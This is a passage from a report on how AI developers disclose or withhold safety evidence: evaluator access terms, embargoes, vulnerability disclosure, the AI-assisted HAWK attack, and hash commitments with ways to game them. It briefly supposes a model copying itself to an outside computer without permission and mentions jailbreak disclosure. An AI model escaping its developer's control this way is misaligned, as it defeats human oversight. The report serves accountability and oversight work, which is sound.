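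| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Redact sensitive information from a broad summary | No independent right to disclose redactions |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Redact narrow categories fixed in advance | Public objections to any redaction |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Request cuts of confidential information and decline to confirm what staff said | The effect of the cuts and any refusal to confirm |

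The terms have generally improved for outsiders, though the monitoring pilot was a step back. OpenAI and Anthropic had both tried to keep significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report that NDTV cites. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but many safety researchers think OpenAI's agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argued this in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She pointed out that the assessors have very narrow assignments, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their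 work.

Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This defeats much of the purpose of interviews, because an employee who thinks the company has misdescribed a risk is unlikely to say so if the company will hear about it first. Von Arx values interviews mainly because employees can point out what outsiders have missed, and assessors cannot learn that by asking the approved employees better questions.

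OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also noted that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learned informally. These are fair points about a first phase, but they don't explain why the company promised more in September.

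Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, which OpenAI had signed voluntarily, and thought the company had picked credible partners. But he noticed that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge. He suspected that the company was retreating to the weaker commitment, and hoped he was wrong.

### Developers choose their testers

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own assessors, and neither uses anything like the random assignment in the Gujarat trial. METR has repeatedly published unwelcome findings, so this is not a criticism of whom they chose. But METR admitted to feeling some pressure during the Hugging Face investigation, and a less scrupulous assessor would feel the same pressure and not disclose it.

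Money can make the dependence worse. In September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic conceded that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it says pooled or government funding would be better.

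Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward. Mowshowitz thought its assignment looked a lot like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in favour of its independence. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat that work as a judgement of whether they are safe.

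Developers have a reason to choose whom they let in, because outsiders might leak information. But a contract can reduce that risk, as shown by Anthropic's rule separating the METR team from the team's colleagues at METR.

Even with good terms of access, an outside team can be too small for the work. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thought the comparison counted against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His firm sells security services, but his point is supported by the Hugging Face investigation, in which three people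 could not read the records of a single incident even with the developer's full cooperation.

### When access can end

Bank examiners also differ from embedded evaluators in that a bank cannot ask them to leave. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI lasts four months, and the voluntary accord would not require OpenAI to renew it. A developer that wanted to avoid a bad report next year could choose other evaluators instead of censoring the report.

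A legal duty to undergo an audit would stop a developer from refusing all scrutiny. Such a duty takes effect in Illinois in 2028. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, uses the findings of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* to argue that Congress should make outside assessment mandatory. But if the developer could still pick the auditor and edit the result, the law might produce something like the old system in Gujarat.

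A legal safe harbour would bar developers from suing independent researchers who test models in good faith, or closing their accounts in retaliation. People with no agreement with the developer, and so no obligations to it, could then test released models and publish without asking permission. This would make them a useful check on evaluators who have grown too close to the developers that host them. But the safe harbour would not let them see an unreleased model, a raw chain of thought or a training record.

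Evaluators who already have access would need protection in case the developer ends it. A contract could set a minimum term, require the developer to give its reasons for ending access early, and let the evaluators publish those reasons along with their findings to that point.

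## Delayed and embargoed publication

An embedded evaluator can read withheld reasoning early, but the public may never get to read it. An embargo instead delays publication until a set date or until a stated condition is met. After that, anyone can look for errors, including critics whom the holder would never have invited to a private review.

### Who can extend the delay

The simplest embargo sets a fixed publication date. Outsiders can see if the holder misses it, and they can plan around it, for example by delaying a decision until the material comes out. They cannot check the material in the meantime. A holder who chose the date alone can usually postpone it without anyone's agreement, unless a contract, a funder or a law prevents this.

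A holder can instead promise to publish when something specific happens, such as the release of a patch for a software flaw, so that the delay lasts about as long as the danger. But whoever controls that condition can prolong the delay. A software company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it, and a researcher who promises to publish after further study could keep extending the study. Outsiders can see whether a patch has been released, but they can't tell when a researcher has studied enough.

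In a staged release, the holder gives the material to a small group first and to others later, or publishes a weak version of a system before a strong one. The holder normally decides when each stage begins. Only the first group can look for errors right away.

Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic therefore offered it first to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, so that they could start securing important software before similar models became widely available.

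Participants at first had to keep their discoveries confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* explains that Anthropic began to let them share their findings after critics objected that the rule left smaller organisations exposed to attack. An Anthropic spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the partners themselves had asked for the confidentiality agreements, according to Tech Brew. The partners had less reason to worry about the delay than organisations outside the programme, which could be running the same faulty software without knowing it.

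### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Computer security has the most developed rules for delayed publication. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the person or company that maintains the program. The finder publishes the flaw once it is patched, or after a deadline, usually 90 days, if no patch has been released.

Anthropic follows a version of it for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software:

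1. Claude identifies a possible flaw. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic sends other findings straight to maintainers without this check, sometimes because they have asked for them.
2. The maintainer receives the report privately, with a suggested fix if Anthropic has one.
3. The maintainer has 90 days to release a patch.
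4. Anthropic discloses the flaw when the patch comes out or the time runs out, whichever happens first. After a patch, it usually holds back the full technical details for longer, so that users can install the patch before attackers learn how to exploit the flaw.

Carlini and colleagues set a deadline of 90 plus 45 days after the private report for publishing the details. The extra 45 days seem to be for users to install the patch.

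The deadline puts pressure on the maintainer only because the maintainer cannot veto publication. Writing a patch takes work and the flaw may be embarrassing, while the users at risk don't know about it and so can't complain. If publication required the maintainer's consent, the maintainer could keep the flaw secret by doing nothing. With a deadline, a maintainer who does nothing is left with a public flaw and no patch. Anthropic did not accept this constraint when METR reviewed its risk reports in early 2026, because it could veto those reviews.

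OpenAI has a more cautious policy for flaws it finds in other companies' software. It keeps its reports private unless the vendor consents, someone is already exploiting the flaw, or publication is necessary to protect the public interest or OpenAI, its products or its customers. OpenAI could use the public-interest exception to publish even if a vendor doesn't respond, but it decides when the exception applies.

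Anthropic will shorten its deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, maintainers will have 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, which Anthropic may refuse. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will try to involve an outside coordinator and will still publish on schedule. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the target is seven days. Anthropic can change a deadline in exceptional circumstances, and says it will explain why.

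The finder, not the maintainer, decides whether to extend the delay. This is sensible, though Anthropic has an interest in the decision, since publishing a flaw also advertises what Claude can do.

Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 of the flaws, about 12%. The outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its reports without their review.

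Delaying the details also delayed the evidence outsiders needed to judge the claims. In April, Carlini and colleagues could discuss only about 1% of what Mythos Preview had found, and they admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. By November, anyone could look up specific flaws in Linux, OpenSSL and PostgreSQL, and Anthropic was keeping a public ledger of sealed findings that readers could check later disclosures against.

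Compliance with the embargo has not always been easy to check. Nearly three weeks after Anthropic launched its public dashboard of findings, the security company VulnCheck complained that ten of them had passed the 90-day deadline without being disclosed, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. VulnCheck also thought parts of the policy contradicted each other. Some of the ten may have been in the additional 45 days. A single final date for each finding would have made it clear whether Anthropic was late.

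### The attack on HAWK

Some flaws are in a system's underlying mathematics rather than in code that a maintainer can patch. In 2026, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find such a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme. These schemes let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK's designers intended it to remain secure against quantum computers, and it was one of nine candidates in the third round of a selection process run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

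HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. To find the secret key, an attacker has to work out how a simple lattice has been disguised. In *HAWK* (2025), van Gent and Ludo Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, showed that knowing a certain kind of symmetry of the lattice would make this much easier. Mythos Preview was the first to find a usable symmetry, in about 60 hours of work that cost roughly $100,000.

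The table gives Anthropic's estimates of how many steps an attacker would need. Anthropic counted the steps differently for HAWK-256, so that row is not directly comparable with the others.

| Version | Steps before the attack | Steps after the attack | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | A practice target for researchers |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | Proposed for real use |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | Proposed for real use |

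The attack makes HAWK-256 about 67 million times easier to break. The larger versions are still far too hard for any attacker to break, but by a smaller margin than their designers had promised.

Anthropic told the HAWK team about the attack in June. It also consulted academics to confirm its findings and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July, it published the attack on its website and announced it on NIST's public mailing list. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme the next day, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records the withdrawal.

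**Who had checked the attack by then?** The researcher who worked with Mythos Preview was not an expert in lattices, so their approval alone was weak evidence that the attack was correct. HAWK's designers were experts and had a strong reason to look for mistakes in an attack on their own scheme. Anthropic thanked them for helping to verify it but, as The Hacker News noted, did not say whether they had examined the proof, run the code or done both. It also did not say that the government and industry recipients had checked anything.

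The best evidence was the attack's output. Anthropic's program recovers a working HAWK-256 key, signs a message with it and confirms that NIST's reference software accepts the signature. The test should take a little under four hours on a large server, and anyone with such a server can repeat it without trusting Anthropic. However, success against HAWK-256 does not directly confirm the estimates for the larger versions.

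Publication let people outside the arrangement make these checks. The fullest account of the discussion on NIST's list is by the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), whose company sells security assessments. A cryptographer replied within about five hours that an independent check had confirmed the result, and the HAWK team announced that it was withdrawing HAWK about 17 hours after the original post. The team said the obvious repairs, such as doubling the scheme's parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive.

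The HAWK team had known about the attack for weeks, so the withdrawal doesn't show that experts settled the matter in 17 hours. The team may have decided to withdraw well before 28 July and waited for the agreed date. Publication was more useful to everyone else, who until then had reason to treat HAWK as a serious candidate.

Other researchers were meanwhile working on the same problem. One of them disclosed a weaker attack in the NIST discussion that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and took a different mathematical approach. The draft was dated 17 July, during Anthropic's embargo. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), which describes another attack, reached a public archive two days after Anthropic's announcement.

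Each of these attacks leaves a lattice problem to solve, and the difficulty of that problem grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For HAWK-512, an earlier method required solving problems in up to 513 dimensions. Mureau and Pellet-Mary reduced this to 385. Anthropic's paper on the attack, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), describes a method that needs only 257. The embargo probably kept some researchers from building on the stronger result, though their separate work also made it more believable that HAWK was weak.

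Publication can also show whether a damaged scheme is worth saving. In 2022, researchers broke SIDH, another proposed defence against quantum computers. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that another expert soon cut the time needed to break its low-security version to ten minutes, and that more general attacks over the following weeks made a rescue unlikely. A few private reviewers would have struggled to explore so many variations of the attack as quickly.

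Anthropic's other main result that day shows why some delay is useful even when no user is in danger. Mythos Preview also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. The attack is still too slow to run in full, so no recovered key can prove that it works. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident in it. If they had published the model's first draft, every interested cryptographer would have had to do that work. Participants in the HAWK discussion had the same worry and called for AI-assisted attacks to come with proofs that a computer can check or demonstrations on smaller targets.

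### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at staged release. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. OpenAI published the smallest version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. During the delay, it gave several universities access to the model so they could study how people might misuse it and how to detect its output.

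In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, released a model of the same size that they had trained using OpenAI's published description, so anyone determined to misuse such a model no longer had to wait for OpenAI to release its own.

When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. But OpenAI had no comparison that could show whether the staged release had prevented harm or the model had never been very dangerous.

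The partners' research was more informative. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version. Since that version was already public, releasing the full model seemed to add little to the risk of convincing fake text. OpenAI learned this because researchers used the delay to measure the danger. If nobody studies the hazard during a delay, the holder is no better able to decide about the next stage of release.

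### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff told the newspaper that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One employee said DeepMind had stopped two papers, one that made Google's Gemini model look less capable or less safe than its rivals and one that revealed vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

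DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that DeepMind blocked papers about security vulnerabilities and said it routinely published them after giving affected companies a chance to fix the flaws.

The reply confirms that DeepMind was changing its policy, but outsiders cannot tell who is right about the individual papers. The embargo is easy to justify because commercial secrets lose value over time. Blocking a paper because it makes the company's model look unsafe would be much harder to defend. A rule that delayed every strategic paper by six months, but let no one reject a paper for its conclusions, would have protected trade secrets without permanently hiding unfavorable findings.

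### What six months costs

Delayed publication helps most when the decisions that depend on the evidence can also be delayed. If a developer releases a model in January and publishes the argument for its safety in July, a critic who finds a serious mistake in August can help improve the next argument, but the public has already been using the model for seven months. Criticism also comes too late to inform a rule that a government writes, or a grant that a donor makes, before the evidence is published.

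HAWK was a good case in this respect because NIST was still choosing its standards. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, since the world was only now moving to new ones. A flaw that researchers find during the selection eliminates a candidate, while the same flaw found ten years later could require replacing software worldwide.

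Evidence about AI models also goes out of date quickly. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* in *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, the length more than doubles in the 135 days that Anthropic allowed for publishing software flaws, and grows about 2.8-fold during a six-month embargo and eightfold in a year.

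A report might correctly conclude in January that the best model cannot carry out a cyberattack that takes a skilled person more than two hours. By July, the best models could be handling tasks that take such a person nearly six hours. The report would still be true of the old model, and readers could still find flaws in its tests, but they could not rely on it to judge the models in use by July.

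Other kinds of withheld reasoning lose less value when publication is delayed. The mathematics of the HAWK attack would have been just as valid a year later. An argument about how training shapes a model's goals may also stay useful for years if developers keep using similar methods. A holder could therefore publish the test results quickly and embargo only the explanation of a sensitive method, although holders often have commercial reasons to do the reverse.

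### Giving defenders time

The best argument for a delay is that defenders need time. When Anthropic published its November figures, nearly 4,500 of the flaws it had reported to maintainers were still unpatched. Publishing all the details at once would have given attackers a long list of targets and defenders more work than they could do. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and Anthropic says it tries to agree with them on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports.

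Defenders benefit from secrecy only until someone else finds the same flaw. The GPT-5.6 attack on HAWK suggests that this can happen soon, even in a difficult branch of mathematics. If HAWK had been protecting bank accounts, Anthropic's embargo would have given users little protection against whoever wrote the other attack. Anthropic's shorter deadlines for 2027 make sense if several AI models can find the same flaws, but they also give maintainers less time to patch, and most of the flaws reported to maintainers are still unpatched. Faster patching would resolve this conflict, while changing the deadline would only change who bears the risk.

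Developers can use much the same procedure for some weaknesses in AI models. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that developers tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models could warn all of them, give them a deadline and then publish. This works as long as the developers can change their models or block the harmful requests, but they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

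### Hazards without a patch

Some information stays dangerous because there is nothing to fix. Biologists faced this problem in 2011, when two laboratories made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*.

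In December 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers back while governments and scientists argued about what to do. Officials looked for a practical way to send the missing details only to people who needed them, such as those who monitor flu outbreaks, but could not find one. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a further delay.

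The board reversed itself in March after reading revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

During those few months, the board's members learned more about the benefits of the research for monitoring the virus, and the revised papers corrected some misunderstandings. For example, Fouchier made clear that ferrets which caught the altered virus through the air had not died of it, contrary to what many people had assumed. The delay therefore improved the public argument about the danger by correcting errors in it, but nobody developed a cure for H5N1 in that time. Six members still voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full, and its publication could not be undone.

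A broken cipher in everyday use would be even harder to handle. Replacing it might take years, and anyone who had recorded messages encrypted with the old cipher could still read them afterwards. Anthropic raised this problem when it published the HAWK attack and said that academics, governments and industry would have to help solve it. A 90-day deadline would probably be too short, but it is not clear who should choose a longer one.

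Without a patch to wait for, a holder can easily end up keeping information secret permanently, as MIRI's policy allowed. The holder could instead set a date for someone else to make a new decision about whether to publish. The information would then be published unless that person gave a public reason for further delay. They might renew the embargo many times, but outsiders would at least know who had renewed it and why. Committing to publish everything on a fixed date would be a worse option if the information could still help someone cause a pandemic on that date.

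## How cryptographic commitments work and how they can be gamed

During an embargo, outsiders cannot tell whether the holder is rewriting the withheld text. A developer could change its safety argument after an accident contradicted it, then publish the new version as the one it had originally relied on. A cryptographic commitment rules this out, because readers can check the released document against a code that the holder published at the start. Forum users have committed to predictions this way, and Anthropic does the same for software flaws it cannot yet disclose.

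### Sealing and opening a document

The code is a hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, which can be written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one.

Committing to a document, *m*, takes four steps:

1. Write *m* and save the exact file.
2. Draw a long random string, *r*, and keep it secret along with the file.
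3. Compute *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where H is the hash function, and publish *c*.
4. Later, publish *r* and *m*. Anyone can then compute H(*r*, *m*) and see whether it equals *c*.

A hash function takes only one input, so the author has to join *r* and *m* in step 3. There must be only one way to separate them. Suppose *r* ends in the digit 1 and *m* begins "5 developers will report a breach". If the author runs the two together, he can later claim that the random string was one character shorter and that he had predicted 15 developers, because both versions give the same hash. Fixing the length of *r* in advance prevents this. George, a pseudonymous LessWrong user who built a web app for sealing predictions, puts a colon between the two parts, which also works as long as the random string cannot contain a colon.

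A good commitment has two properties:

- **Hiding** means that *c* does not help anyone learn *m* before the author opens the seal. It depends on the hash function being one-way, so that nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to the input. Strictly speaking, one-wayness only stops people from recovering the whole input. Cryptographers also assume that a hash reveals nothing about part of the input to someone who does not know *r*.
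- **Binding** means that the author cannot open *c* with a different text. It depends on collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding one for SHA-256 by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

### One prediction from start to finish

Suppose a researcher called Maya finds a weakness in how AI companies isolate their models. She expects it to cause an accident, but describing the weakness would help someone exploit it. On 4 January 2027 she writes a text file with her name, the date and this prediction: "Between 1 February and 31 July 2027, at least one AI developer will publicly confirm that one of its models copied itself, without permission, to a computer outside the developer's control."

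Her computer generates a random string of 64 characters, puts it in front of the text and computes the SHA-256 hash of the result. She posts the hash on a public register with a note saying that it commits her to a prediction about AI accidents, which she will reveal on 1 August. She keeps the string and the file in two safe places. If she loses either, or if a text editor changes even a line break in the file, she can no longer prove what she predicted.

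In June, a developer confirms such an accident. On 1 August, Maya publishes the string and the file, and readers can confirm in less than a second that the hash matches. They then know that this text existed in January and that the prediction came true.

Readers still don't know whether Maya found a real weakness or made a lucky guess. Suppose the prediction had an 80% chance of coming true if the weakness was real and a 10% chance otherwise. Its success then makes the odds that the weakness was real 8 times higher. A reader who had put the probability at 20% should raise it to 67%. If July had ended without an accident, the same reader should have lowered it to about 5%.

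These figures depend on Maya having sealed only one prediction, which the hash cannot show.

### Guessable texts and vague ones

The random string is needed because readers can easily guess a short prediction. If an author seals the word "yes" without one, anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which matches. A full sentence is not much safer if readers know roughly what it is about. An ordinary computer can compute millions of hashes a second, so it can try a billion combinations of company, model and release date within minutes. Somebody could also prepare a table of hashes for common predictions, which is why George's app adds a random string to each prediction.

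A reader would also have to guess the random string, and a 256-bit string has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. The author needs a new string for every seal because opening a seal makes its string public.

Vague predictions benefit the author at readers' expense, because the commitment fixes a prediction's words but not their meaning. "AI agents will soon cause a serious security incident" would fit something in almost any year, and the author can decide afterwards what counted as serious. An author can also commit to a long document containing fifty forecasts and later draw attention to the six that came true.

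### A perfect record from 1,024 seals

Suppose a man who wants to look like a brilliant forecaster chooses ten yes-or-no questions about the coming year. He writes out all 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, hashes each set together with its own random string, and publishes the hashes in different places so that nobody will count them. At the end of the year, he reveals the one set that is entirely right, along with its random string, and never mentions the other 1,023.

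The hash matches, the date is genuine and the text is unchanged. A reader who knows of only one seal would think someone guessing had less than a 0.1% chance of a record this good.

This is an extreme case of selective reveal, which means opening only the commitments that turned out well and leaving the others sealed. Far fewer seals are enough to mislead people. Suppose Maya was guessing and sealed twenty predictions about unrelated events, each with a 10% chance of happening. She would have had an 88% chance of at least one success. A reader who knew she had sealed twenty predictions but saw only one success should raise the probability that she knew something from 20% to about 22%, not to 67%.

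A developer that publishes only its favourable reviews misleads people in the same way, but each review takes someone weeks of work, while a hash takes almost no effort to produce.

Selective reveal can happen without a plan to deceive. An author whose prediction failed may never get round to opening the commitment, or may decide the prediction was not a serious attempt. At a company, the employee who kept the random string may have left. Outsiders cannot distinguish these cases from a commitment that stays sealed because the text is still dangerous.

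### One hash for twelve predictions

All of these problems can arise when the hash function works as intended. *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2005) described a way to defeat binding itself. In the paper's example, Nostradamus publishes a hash in a newspaper advertisement in January 2006. A year later, he produces a document with that hash. It contains some rambling and the correct closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, which he wrote in after they were known.

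The attack exploits the way MD5, SHA-256 and many other hash functions read a file. They take it one block at a time and update an internal state after each block, and the last state becomes the hash. If two different files lead to the same state, adding the same text to both will give them the same hash. Cryptopals' *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack*, an exercise for programmers, explains how a cheat could use this to "predict" all 2,430 games of a baseball season:

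1. Before the season, the cheat generates a large number of states, say 2ᵏ.
2. He arranges them in pairs and finds blocks that bring both members of each pair to the same next state. This halves the number of states.
3. He repeats this until only one state is left, and publishes the hash that results from it. He also has to fix the length of the final document, because the hash depends on it.
4. After the season, he writes down the real scores and tries one random block after another until one of them leads to any of the original 2ᵏ states.
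5. He adds the blocks that lead from there to the final state. The finished document has the hash he published before the season.

A larger collection of states makes step 4 easier but takes longer to prepare. For a hash of *n* bits, preparation takes roughly 2 to the power (*n*/2 + *k*/2 + 2) steps, and the search in step 4 takes about 2 to the power (*n* − *k*). The total is smallest when these two numbers are about equal. For MD5, which produces a 128-bit hash, Kelsey and Kohno put the minimum at 2⁸⁷.

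This would have been far too much work for most cheats, but MD5 also has flaws that make collisions much easier to find. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger used those flaws to carry out a simpler version in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (2007). On 30 November 2007 they announced that a Sony PlayStation 3 had correctly predicted the next president, and published the MD5 hash of their prediction. CWI, the Dutch institute where Stevens worked, kept up the pretence a week later in a notice titled *PlayStation 3 used to predict next US president* (2007).

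The researchers had made twelve PDF files, each naming a different winner, and all twelve had the same hash. The named winners included Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton. Each file contained a hidden image with room for random-looking data, and the researchers chose this data so that the hash function reached the same internal state for two different files. Each such collision reduced the number of different states by one, so merging all twelve files took eleven collisions. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation and an ordinary PC.

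Nothing in any one file revealed that the others existed. Adding a random string would not have helped, because the author chooses that too. Stevens and colleagues explained the trick on the same page because they wanted to persuade people to stop using MD5.

They could handle only the outcomes they had prepared for, unlike the cheater in Kelsey and Kohno's attack. They had started with eight files and added four after the announcement of the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, including one that named Al Gore, who had shared the prize.

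Neither version threatens a commitment made with SHA-256 today. Both require collisions, and nobody has published one for the full function. Kelsey and Kohno's method would take about 2¹⁷² steps against a 256-bit hash. A machine that computed a billion billion hashes a second could do the 2⁸⁷ steps for MD5 in about five years, but would need about 10²⁶ years for SHA-256. A collision-finding method discovered in 2035 would not by itself let Maya open her 2027 seal with a different text, because a cheat has to prepare the collisions before publishing the hash.

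### Keeping count of the seals

Preventing selective disclosure and vague wording requires rules about how authors publish, open and count their commitments, since a better hash function solves neither problem.

| Problem | Repair | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The author opens only the successes | A numbered public register with no deletions, and a total declared in advance | The author registers under several names |
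| The author never opens the seal | An opening deadline, after which an unopened seal counts as a failure | The author still has a good reason for secrecy |
| The wording fits many outcomes | Resolution criteria published in clear | The criteria give away the secret |
| The author backdates the hash | A timestamp from a third party | The author already knew the outcome |
| Readers guess the text | A new random string for each seal | The author loses the string |
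| Several texts share one hash | A hash function with no known collisions | Somebody has found a collision and kept it quiet |

Together, the first two repairs would defeat the man with 1,024 seals. His sets contain 10,240 answers, and exactly half are right, so his full record is no better than chance. George's app does not let users delete claims, because they could otherwise seal many similar ones and remove those that failed.

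A declared total means little if authors can register under as many names as they like. The register's operator therefore has to know who each author is, even if the public does not. Each entry also has to be limited to one text. Otherwise, an author can put a thousand hashes in a list, publish a single hash of that list, and later reveal only the prediction that came true.

Counting unopened commitments as failed predictions penalizes authors who have a good reason to keep their text secret. If nobody has fixed the weakness that Maya found, she may not want to publish a text that points to it, even though her prediction came true. But excusing her would let any author hide a failed prediction by claiming that the text is too dangerous to publish. She could instead show the text to a trusted reviewer, who would check it against the hash and report only whether the prediction had succeeded.

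Opening commitments automatically would take the choice away from the author. George's app publishes each claim on a date its author selected, but George admits that it has to store the claim in a form he could decrypt early. Timed-release encryption could solve this by preventing anyone from decrypting a claim before a set time, but George thinks it is not mature enough to use. Even with such encryption, automatic opening would be a poor choice for hazardous material, because the author could not stop it if the material were still dangerous.

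Resolution criteria state in advance what would make a prediction true, by what date, and who will decide. For a set of yes-or-no questions, the author can publish the questions and seal only the answers. Readers then know every possible text and could test each one against the seal, so the author must add a secret random string before sealing to keep the answers hidden. If the question itself would reveal the hazard, as it might in Maya's case, the author can give the criteria to a referee.

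The date of a seal is only as reliable as the independent record of when the hash appeared. An author's own website is weak evidence because the author can edit it. The page with the PlayStation prediction lists its last modification date as March 2009, four months after the election. A printed newspaper is stronger evidence. So is a timestamping service that links each new hash to the earlier ones, because backdating an entry would require changing every entry after it. The Bitcoin ledger works similarly.

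Even a perfect timestamp shows only that the text existed by a certain date. A developer could test its new model in March, seal a "prediction" of the results in April and reveal it with the official announcement in May. Sealed predictions are most convincing when they concern events that the author neither controls nor hears about first. The sealed text should also include the author's name. Otherwise, someone else could copy the hash on the day it appeared and claim the prediction once the real author revealed it.

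### Sealed arguments

With these repairs, a sealed prediction can give outsiders good reason to take its author seriously, because they can check it against events without reading the reasoning. They cannot check a sealed argument in the same way. A developer that publishes the hash of a secret safety case shows that the document exists and that it cannot change the text later. But the case may contain an obvious mistake, which nobody outside can find until the developer reveals the text.

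A prediction can also come true even if the argument for it is wrong. The accident Maya predicted might have happened through some other weakness, and her whole analysis could be mistaken. Readers can discover this only by reading the analysis. If MIRI had sealed its research notes in 2018, the seals would not have helped anyone correct the research while it was under way. Opening the notes in 2020 could have helped outsiders work out which of Soares's three explanations for the failure was right.

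Sealing an argument is still a useful supplement to the other methods. An outside reviewer can publish the hash of the document they read, so readers can later check whether the developer released the same version. A developer can seal each redacted passage separately and open each one when the reason for keeping it secret expires. Researchers who want credit for an idea they consider dangerous to publish can prove they had it by a certain date. All of these uses depend on someone eventually opening the seal, and a developer has little reason to be careful with the argument if it never expects to do so.

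### Proving a calculation on secret data

Other cryptographic methods can prove facts about a secret document before anyone opens it. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The usual illustration of a zero-knowledge proof involves a red ball and a green ball that look the same to a colour-blind man. A friend tells him that they are different colours. The man holds the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the man is convinced that the balls differ, but he hasn't learned which one is red.

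Similar methods work for calculations. A developer could publish *c*, the commitment to a file of test results. It could then prove, without revealing any individual result, that it knows a file matching *c* and that a stated program run on this file gives a failure rate below 2%.

The proof shows that the calculation was done correctly, but not where the data came from, so the developer could have invented the results or sealed only the best of several test runs. Producing the proof also takes far more computing than the calculation, a serious obstacle when the calculation involves running a large AI model.

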